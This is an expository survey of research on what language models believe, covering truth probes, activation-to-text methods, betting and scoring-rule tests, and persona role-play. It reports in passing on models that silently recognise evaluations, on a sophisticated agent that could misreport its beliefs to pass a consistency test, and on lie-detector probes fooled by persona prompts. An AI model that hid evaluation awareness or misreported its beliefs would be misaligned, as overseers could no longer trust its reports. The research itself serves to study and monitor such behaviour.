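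A split corpus also makes intermediate readings hard to interpret. If a well-calibrated probe reads 0.6 for "The Solar System has eight planets", that could be the model's credence or the share of writers it expects to agree. An output of 0.6 is ambiguous in the same way, but activations can represent both quantities at once. A model that resembles the astronomer in the library should contain one direction that reads about 1 for eight planets and another that reads 0.6. The small arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues similarly represented a true answer and a false one at once. Finding two directions would show that the model distinguishes what is true from what people write, but we would need other evidence to tell which direction is which.

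### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. Newer methods describe activations in words, so they can reveal information that researchers weren't looking for.

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It gives a list of the words that an activation inclines the model to use, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, the researchers ran the model on a thousand ordinary texts and calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same position and every later one. They averaged the results into a single table of numbers, *J*. To read an activation *h*, the lens skips the remaining layers and computes

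softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where *norm* rescales the list, *W* is the model's usual way of scoring tokens and *softmax* is the formula that converts scores into probabilities. The averaging removes what is special to one text and leaves the model's general readiness to mention a concept.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it did so, along with words related to introspection. Researchers can also use the method to alter concepts. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out the country before it can name the capital. Swapping the concept of that country for another can change the answer, so the model was using the concept.

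These readings are lists of single tokens, so concepts that take several tokens are hard to find, and the readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the lens as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. In a discussion of the review, one reader reported testing whether the lens could detect a small model that secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only weighed the words in the text, but this lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) presented an improved version of the lens that groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the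 intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

As a test of belief, the lens has the limitation Chalmers described. "Wall" and "Moon" would appear in the list whether the model accepts or rejects the myth. If "myth" also appeared, that would be a good hint that the model rejects it, but a model can represent the word without applying it to the claim.

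An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in plain English. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example because the answer was in the instructions the other model had just read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this restricts the training to a narrow range of questions, so the oracle has to generalise to the rest. Researchers could ask an oracle whether a model believes the Great Wall myth, but they couldn't train it on the right answers to such questions without already knowing what models believe.

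Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for answers by using two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction:

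L = average of |h − reconstruction|²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of *L* to the loss from always guessing the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude summarise the text that led to each activation. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries and the reconstructor to read them. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, which further training raised to 0.6–0.8.

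The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Researchers can also change the model by editing the descriptions. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the new endings included "mouse" and "house".

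### How far to trust the words

Training doesn't require a description to be true, or even related to the activation's meaning. It only requires that the reconstructor can recover the activation from the description, so a description could identify an activation without revealing what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result from Chalnev, who developed the method independently. The descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

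Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but can include invented details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training makes descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also increases the number of unsupported details. A variant that models the whole range of activations that could fit a description kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

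Invention is a particular risk with disputed claims. The verbaliser is a language model trained on text about the Great Wall. If it describes an activation as "a common myth about the Great Wall", the word "myth" may come from the activation, or the verbaliser may have detected only the topic and added what writers usually say about it. To find out which, a researcher could edit "myth" to "fact" in the description, convert the change back into activations and check whether the model's answers start to support the claim.

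Researchers can't check the descriptions against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on indirect evidence when they looked for cases in which Claude believed it was taking part in a test but didn't mention it. Descriptions of this belief were more common when Claude really was in a test than when it was serving ordinary users, and they became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Descriptions that are more common when a belief would be reasonable are fairly good evidence of that belief. This kind of evidence is harder to get for a myth or a disputed definition, because there is less agreement about when the belief would be reasonable.

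Demand for these methods is growing because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Lindsey also gives the trend as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to turn from fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

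## Belief as what guides bets and choices

Researchers who infer a model's beliefs from its activations need an independent check, and the model's behavior can provide one. Someone who claims to be certain it will rain but won't risk ten pounds to win one probably isn't certain. On this approach, a model believes a claim to the degree that it acts as though the claim were true when the outcome depends on whether it is.

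Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring degrees of belief by the odds at which a person will bet. According to *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*, he wanted a psychological method because telling people to believe something to degree two thirds is no use unless we know what believing it to that degree means. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently. If a ticket pays 1 when P is true and nothing when P is false, someone with a credence of 0.6 in P should be willing to buy it for up to 0.60 and to sell it for anything above that.

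### A sure loss

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that there are eight planets (P) and 0.5 that there aren't (not-P). If a ticket pays 1 when its claim is true, the model should pay 0.70 for a ticket on P and 0.50 for a ticket on not-P, or 1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model loses 0.20 either way. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.5, it would lose by selling the pair for 0.90 and then owing 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against someone exactly when that person's credences break the laws of probability. The loss doesn't show which credence is mistaken, and someone with coherent credences can still be badly wrong.

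Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of outcomes such as a film's review score. They checked whether the models' probabilities added up to 1, whether the models rated a broader event at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether they gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions together, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

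This improvement is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because a model with access to its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. If it has already given P a probability of 0.7, it can subtract to get 0.3 for not-P without having any belief about planets.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Instead of offering bets, researchers can ask for a probability and score it. A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on the reported probability and on what turns out to be true. The rule is proper if people expect the smallest penalty when they report their actual credence. The best-known example is the squared error, or Brier score. For a credence *c* and a report *r*, the expected penalty is

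c × (1 − r)² + (1 − c) × r² = c × (1 − c) + (r − c)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *c*. Someone with a credence of 0.6 therefore expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, an honest report of 0.6 would incur an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 1 only 0.40, so exaggerating would reduce the average penalty. The log loss that developers use in pre-training is proper, like the squared error.

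### Who settles the bet

Bets are useful for testing what a model trained on conflicting text believes, because their terms specify how the result is decided. Suppose we offer two tickets, each paying 1 if the answer is "eight", to a model trained on the corpus in which sixty passages give the number of planets as eight and forty give it as nine. Astronomers settle the first ticket, and the number on a page drawn at random from the corpus settles the second. Models that all write "eight" with a probability of 0.6 should pay different prices.

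| What the model believes | Price of the astronomers' ticket | Price of the random-page ticket |
|---|---|---|
| There are probably eight planets, and writers tell the truth | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| There are certainly eight, but 40% of writers say nine | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| There are certainly nine, but 60% of writers say eight | 0 | 0.60 |

The first price is the model's credence about planets, and the second is its forecast of what people write. Another ticket can show how the two are connected. It pays 1 if the page says "eight", but the seller refunds the price if the astronomers don't decide on eight. The unsure model should pay 1.00 for this ticket, because it expects everyone to write "eight" if that is the truth. The model that is certain of eight should pay only 0.60.

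However, this method works only when someone can settle the bet. Astronomers can say how many planets their definition allows, and an astronaut on the Moon can look for the Great Wall, but nobody can settle a bet on free will. When experts are the only available judges, the price the model puts on a bet shows what it expects them to decide, which may differ from what it believes. For example, its price for a bet on whether Pluto will be a planet in 2030 shows how it expects astronomers to vote.

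### Playing with invented money

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions and asked three other models to predict which answers would be right. In half the runs, the predictors also bet an invented currency, LLMCoin, at even odds. They started with a million coins, could bet up to 100,000 on each prediction, and were told to finish with as many as possible.

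Of the 170 stakes of 40,000 coins or more, 168 (98.8%) were on correct predictions. Accuracy was 89% for stakes between 10,000 and 40,000, 76% for those between 1,000 and 10,000, and 74% for smaller ones. Betting may also have slightly improved overall accuracy, which was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The stakes ranked the predictions well but didn't measure credence. At even odds, a prediction with a 74% chance of being right is an excellent bet, yet the models bet almost nothing on many such predictions. A player who cared only about expected winnings would have bet close to the maximum on the ten or so surest predictions in the first round and the one-coin minimum on the rest. The study also didn't ask the predictors to state their confidence without betting, so it can't show that stakes reveal more than asking directly would.

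Models were much less sensible about their own chances in debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models. After each speech, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 that they would win. The average bet rose from 72.9 to 83.3 over a debate, and in 61.7% of debates both sides ended at 75 or higher. In those debates, a bookmaker could have sold each side a ticket for 0.75 that paid 1 if that side won, collecting 1.50 and paying out 1. When models debated copies of themselves and the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average bet still rose from 50 to 57.1.

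Nothing in the debate depended on these bets, so they were only ratings. The models may also have been playing a confident advocate. People can be overconfident too. In a 2007 study, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

### Betting against a stated belief

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that seven models stated with the bets they made. They asked each model how likely the event was in each of 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet from an imaginary $100. If the market gives an event a probability of 0.454 and the model gives it 0.554, the model should bet on "yes". To maximise the logarithm of its wealth, one of two goals the researchers set, it should stake (0.554 − 0.454)/(1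 − 0.454) of its money, or about $18.30.

Each model bet on the side its own stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Most of the models bet on the correct side when asked about a fair coin, so they understood the task. Their bets under the two goals also agreed closely in direction, so they weren't betting at random.

Seeing the market's figure might have changed a model's estimate, but an estimate that moved only partway towards that figure would still be on the same side of it. When the two numbers were close, small fluctuations could move the estimate to the other side, but they would produce mismatches between estimate and bet at most about half the time. The GPT models' bets mismatched more often than that, so something more systematic must have affected them.

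The stated beliefs were also flawed. When Pal and colleagues gave the models more measurements for patients who might have diabetes, every model except GPT-4o became worse at predicting the diagnosis.

Other studies found similar gaps between belief and action. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence helped predict their mistakes, but they kept answering even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties and abstaining would have scored better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models failed to act well on accurate estimates, whether the models had written them down or researchers had decoded them from activations. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), however, models chose experiments that matched their stated beliefs fairly well.

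### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence that stronger models act on something like a credence comes from Smolin and Wilder. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for a probability in three ways and for 13 decisions, most of them in matched sets. Suppose that a bet wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. A model with credence *c* that wants the most points on average should accept if

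c × r > 1 − c, or c > 1/(r + 1).

If missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm (*r* = 2), the model should act on any probability above one third. It should make the same decision whether the prompt gives that ratio or the 33.3% threshold.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions were good for the most capable models, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve them. In the best models, the probability a model gave when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. When the prompt described the decision as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

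These results are more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues partly because the models are newer and partly because the main test is easier to do well on. Predictions can rank cases correctly even if they are all too high, but to bet correctly against a market, a model's estimate has to be on the right side of the market price.

The inferred belief depends partly on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

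Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probabilities reflect all the information it uses to make decisions. If they do, then among patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it decides to diagnose should be no more likely to be ill than those it doesn't. The researchers see this test as applying Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. They ran it on four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5.

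In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the illness that was missing from the stated probability, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and 15% for Llama. So the stronger models' stated probabilities were a good but incomplete account of what they acted on.

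### Confidence that tracks commitment

A state can guide a model's choices even if it is a poor indicator of what is true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models a question and then how confident they were in their answers. Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they reported their confidence.

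Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning. Their reported confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It was better at predicting whether they would stand by an answer, with a median advantage of 0.13 when they rated their confidence in words. The probabilities the models gave to the answer options separated right from wrong better (0.62 to 0.80), but were usually little or no better at predicting whether the models would stand by an answer than whether it was right.

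A gap like this could arise even if reported confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model answers whenever its confidence is above some level, its confidence will predict the decision well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that overlapped with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, shifting the activations along a direction associated with reported confidence also changed how often the model stood by its answers.

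Reported confidence in these models therefore resembles what Bratman called acceptance, such as a lawyer's working assumption that a client is innocent. It guides decisions, as a belief does, but the option probabilities track the truth more closely. A researcher who equates belief with whatever guides choices would pick reported confidence, the less accurate of the two.

### The model cannot be paid

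A person who bets carelessly loses money. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model can't be paid, and that it is unclear whether one would care about money even if it had a bank account. LLMCoin exists only as a word in a prompt. A model could therefore write down a large stake just because a confident gambler would.

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker answers this objection by saying that training rewards can take the place of money, since developers train models with scoring rules such as the log loss. The speaker concedes that later fine-tuning has a different effect. A bigger difficulty is that the log loss rewards a model for predicting text, regardless of what it believes about the subject.

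Developers can instead fine-tune a model on the Brier score of its stated confidence, as *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes. This rewards good probabilities about the subject itself, but someone has to supply the answers. If the answer key contains the Great Wall myth, a model scores best by giving the myth a probability of 1. Training may also create the credence that researchers hoped to uncover, because it changes the model.

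Another reply is to set tasks that a model would get wrong if it relied on a false belief. Suppose a model has to choose equipment for photographing the Great Wall from the Moon. It has acted on the myth if it picks an ordinary camera, and on the facts if it works out that the lens must show detail about 20,000 times finer than the eye can see. The test works even if the model doesn't care about money, as long as it pursues the task. Researchers use similar tasks to test whether a model believes claims they have implanted by training.

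But a false belief doesn't always cause failure. Joshi had models play a form of chess in which each side can secretly move royal status from its king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. Every turn, a model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and one of them was. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, which may partly explain the low success rate. A model with such poor beliefs can still win, so its record of wins wouldn't reveal them.

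Failure isn't always due to a false belief either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models decided whether to take on tasks where failure carried a penalty. All of them were overconfident, although most could predict their own success better than chance. A model that takes on too many tasks may be misjudging its ability, or it may have a habit of agreeing to help.

### Choices reflect goals too

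We can infer what someone believes from a bet, or from their carrying an umbrella, only if we know what they want. Ramsey assumed that people do whatever they think is most likely to get them what they want, so we have to infer both their beliefs and their goals from the same choices.

Ramsey got around this by starting with something the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails. Their credence in heads must then be one half, however much they value the prizes. We can then use the coin to measure how much they value other things, and use those values to measure their other credences. The same procedure could work for a model whose preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next.

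It can still go wrong if the prizes are worth more when a particular claim is true. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that there are eight planets, but values each coin twice as much if there are, perhaps because its user is hoping for that answer. The most it should pay for a ticket on eight is the price *x* at which

0.6 × 2 × (1 − x) = 0.4 × x

which gives 0.75. A model with a credence of 0.75 and no such preference would pay the same. No series of bets on the planets, paid in those coins, could tell the two models apart.

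Yamin and colleagues can test a model without knowing its preferences. They assume only that how much the model values an action depends on whether the patient is ill, and not on other details of the case. This makes their test widely applicable, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass it while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. For example, a model with a reason to hide its belief that there are eight planets could price every ticket as though there were nine.

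## The beliefs of the model, the assistant and the characters it plays

A model that prices every ticket as though there were nine planets may be hiding its belief that there are eight. It may also be playing a character who rejects the vote that reclassified Pluto, and then it is unclear whose beliefs the prices reflect. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval astronomer, and it writes that the Sun goes round the Earth. If anything believes this, it could be the network (the weights and the activations they produce), the default assistant (the helpful character that answers when nobody has asked for another), or the astronomer, who exists only in that conversation.

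### Actors and authors

Words like "believes" and "lies" are hard to avoid when describing a chatbot, but taken literally they exaggerate its resemblance to a person. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest describing a chatbot's behaviour, including apparent deception and apparent self-awareness, as role-play. We can then say that the astronomer believes the Sun goes round the Earth without attributing that belief to the model, just as we can say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer without attributing that belief to the actor. If the default assistant is also a role, its firm answer of "eight" doesn't show that the network believes anything.

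Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, develop this idea into an account of training in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They think it makes sense to discuss the beliefs of a character in a story the network writes, and so those of the assistant, but that it "may be fraught" to attribute beliefs to the network itself.

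One way to express this is to treat the probability of an answer as an average over personas:

P(answer | text) = sum over personas of P(persona | text) × P(answer | persona, text)

Training can change the weights on the personas, as a request to play an astronomer does. Marks and colleagues mention a model that, after finetuning on archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states. Suppose the network initially gives a 19th-century speaker a probability of 1%, and that such a speaker would use the archaic name for a bird half the time, while a modern speaker would use it once in a thousand times. One archaic name then multiplies the odds on the 19th-century speaker by 500, from 1:99 to about 5:1. The model's answer about the states changes because the likely speaker has changed, although the training included nothing about the number of states.

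This account still requires the network to have something like knowledge. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network probably doesn't know the right number either. To tell whether only the assistant is wrong or the network is too, we have to ask what the network knows, even if we hesitate to call that belief.

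They are also unsure whether the assistant explains everything an AI system does. On one view, the network has aims of its own and the assistant is only a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. If the first view is right, knowing what the assistant believes could be little help in predicting what the system will do.

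In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers assigns "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. The term leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs. On this view, the medieval astronomer and the assistant in another conversation could be two believers running on the same weights.

Chalmers also distinguishes playing a role from realising it. An actor can play a doctor by saying what doctors say, whereas a medical student eventually becomes one. A system that realised the astronomer would have the astronomer's quasi-beliefs instead of only voicing them. Dung and Thormann (2026) consider the line between role-play and genuine agency ambiguous and try to specify what evidence would settle it. For beliefs, it would be useful to test whether playing a character changes what the network represents as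 true.

### Playing Darwin

Darwin would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that plays Darwin comes to represent such claims as true. Their 15 historical personas were ten real people, such as Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they prepared 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed and 120 false claims on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a difference in how the model represents them should reflect the persona's beliefs.

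They gave models these personas in four ways, and added a fifth kind of training for comparison.

- In prompting, a preface describes the person, the period, a way of speaking and the limits of the person's knowledge.
- In in-context learning, the prompt contains up to 32 questions about the person's life with answers in the first person, but never the person's name.
- Persona finetuning trains the model further on 300 questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered in character.
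- Character training starts from a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that follow it, and training teaches the model to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers. The model then trains on the character's descriptions of itself.
- Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow training. The researchers finetuned a model on bad medical advice, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 6% of its answers to open-ended questions.

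The researchers measured the effect with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Finetuning can change the direction that represents truth, so they trained a new probe for each finetuned model. They also wrote a false claim as the model's own answer, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

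| Training | Rise in the probe's reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona finetuning made Llama a convincing Darwin without much changing what it represented as true. It spoke as the character in 98.4% of its answers about who it was, but the average reading for the character's false beliefs rose only to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims from the period that are still true. When challenged, it often withdrew the false claim but stayed in character. It maintained the claims that are still true 64.9% of the time under challenge, so it wasn't just yielding to any objection.

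Prompting and in-context learning also had little effect. They lowered the readings for every kind of statement, but less for the character's false beliefs than for the matched claims. Part of this gap did not depend on the particular character. With in-context learning, the gap on Llama was 0.88 in the probe's raw units, but facts about other historical people produced a gap of 0.67, and facts copied from Wikipedia a gap of 0.36.

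A second classifier identified from the activations, with 95.2% accuracy, which false claims a persona would have accepted. The direction it used was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so Llama represents "this person would agree" separately from "this is true".

Character training went further. Llama stood by the character's errors, and it denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The size of the internal change is less certain. At a later layer, the rise relative to the matched claims was 0.201 with the new probes, only 0.04 with the probe trained on the original Llama, and 0.39 with that probe's direction and a new scale. All three figures are increases, but they differ too much to establish how much of the character's worldview the network had absorbed.

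The figures for emergent misalignment also need care, because they concern different claims. The rise of 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for those who ordered them, not for the beliefs of Darwin's time. The 56% covers 13 kinds of false claim, and the model also defended factual errors whose probe readings had hardly changed. It defended true claims less often than false ones, at 35%. Some of this looks more like stubbornness than belief. Still, Sturgeon and colleagues found that character finetuning changed the probe readings less than emergent misalignment did with the same amount of data. On Llama, with about 7,000 examples, the changes were 0.17 and 0.44. They suggest that character finetuning directs a model to a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world.

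### The assistant as the reference point

For their probe readings, Sturgeon and colleagues presented each claim as something the user had written, so the model might never have made the claim itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models write the false answers themselves. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a phlogiston chemist and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Each model answered each of the 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona who disagrees, which makes 8,916 answers.

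The researchers defined the model's "default belief" as what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five of the assistant's answers to each question. They counted a persona's answer as a lie if it contradicted the default belief, for safety reasons, since a user can be misled whatever the cause. Whether role-play is lying is a separate question. Their definition uses the assistant's answers as the reference point without settling whether the network itself believes anything.

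Many lie detectors seemed to work on these answers, but a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt, because every true answer followed a prompt for a helpful assistant and every false one followed a prompt for a persona. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the model processed "the Moon landing was real" and "the government faked it" as two replies by the same conspiracy theorist. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

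| What the researchers trained the probe on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts following instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
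| The same, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The collapse was worse on other models. One probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3, and another from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4. To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues tested three properties that usually accompany truth.

A probe meant to detect belief may instead track likelihood, since an assistant normally gives true answers a higher probability. One test reversed this with a game in which false answers earned points, until the model gave nearly all the probability to the false answer. In the persona test, the model was told to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs will prefer 13 to 42. In the compliance test, the model was told to give an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum of 7 and 6 appeared in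 round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience will prefer the wrong answer. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this last test. The ninth scored 0.956, but in two other tests it ranked the false answer above the true one in most cases.

The researchers' own probe is a corrected version of a simple one. Its training data consists of plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with questions in which an instruction demands the wrong answer. For example, the model may be told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" still counts as the true answer, although it disobeys the instruction and the model is very unlikely to give it. The probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove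 those confounds. Its result under a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. With that prompt, the AUROC was 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

A model playing a flat-earther therefore still has information in its activations that distinguishes the assistant's answer from the flat-earther's. But the researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the default belief was always true. The results can't show whether the probe would follow the assistant or the facts if the assistant believed the Great Wall myth. Other confounds probably remain. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests on Gemma 4, yet it was the probe that fell to 0.171. The repaired probe was also weaker on some fictional characters, with a low of 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3.

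### Representations that reverse during a conversation

These personas came from a short prompt and a single question. In a longer conversation, a model can move much further from its usual answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Their margin is the probe's reading for the factual answer minus its reading for the non-factual one, summed over all the questions. A negative margin means that the probe gives higher readings to the non-factual answers overall.

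They first told Gemma that it was opposite day, so it should answer every question falsely. After a few exchanges the margin turned negative, perhaps because the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. They added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, a repair much like the one von Klinski and colleagues made, and used the improved probe from then on.

The probe's ratings still reversed after a scripted conversation in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe then rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. On general science questions, the probe still rated true answers as more factual, with accuracy at 95%. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the researchers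 had to count "no" as the factual answer to questions about its experiences, which is more open to dispute.

Both conversations were scripts from elsewhere, which the researchers replayed as though Gemma had written them. A conversation in which Gemma did write its own replies gave similar results. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a model named Gemma becoming conscious. The reversals were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so results from small models may understate the problem.

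Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows or believes. The rapid switching in the argument supports this, since a person who changed their mind with every speech would hardly have a belief on the matter. But the reversals are also evidence against the idea that the probe detects beliefs that stay the same in every role. The probe still worked on general science, so a general failure of the probe doesn't explain the reversals. Either the model's representation of truth about chakras depends on the role, or the probe detects something like "the right answer in this conversation", which matches the truth on most subjects.

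Context can change these representations even when nobody assigns a role. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters support or reject statements, with and without an accompanying document. For each statement, they subtracted the activations just before a false answer from those just before a true one. This gives a truth vector, *v*. They then measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without the document:

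cos θ = (v_with · v_without) / (|v_with| × |v_without|)

The angle between the two vectors was nearly 90 degrees in the early layers, was smallest in the middle layers, and then stayed level or grew again in the later ones. Documents turned the vector more when they contradicted what the models had learned than when they agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a contradicting document turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated text did. Documents also tended to make the vector longer, which moves true and false answers further apart. But neither change consistently matched changes in the probabilities of the models' answers.

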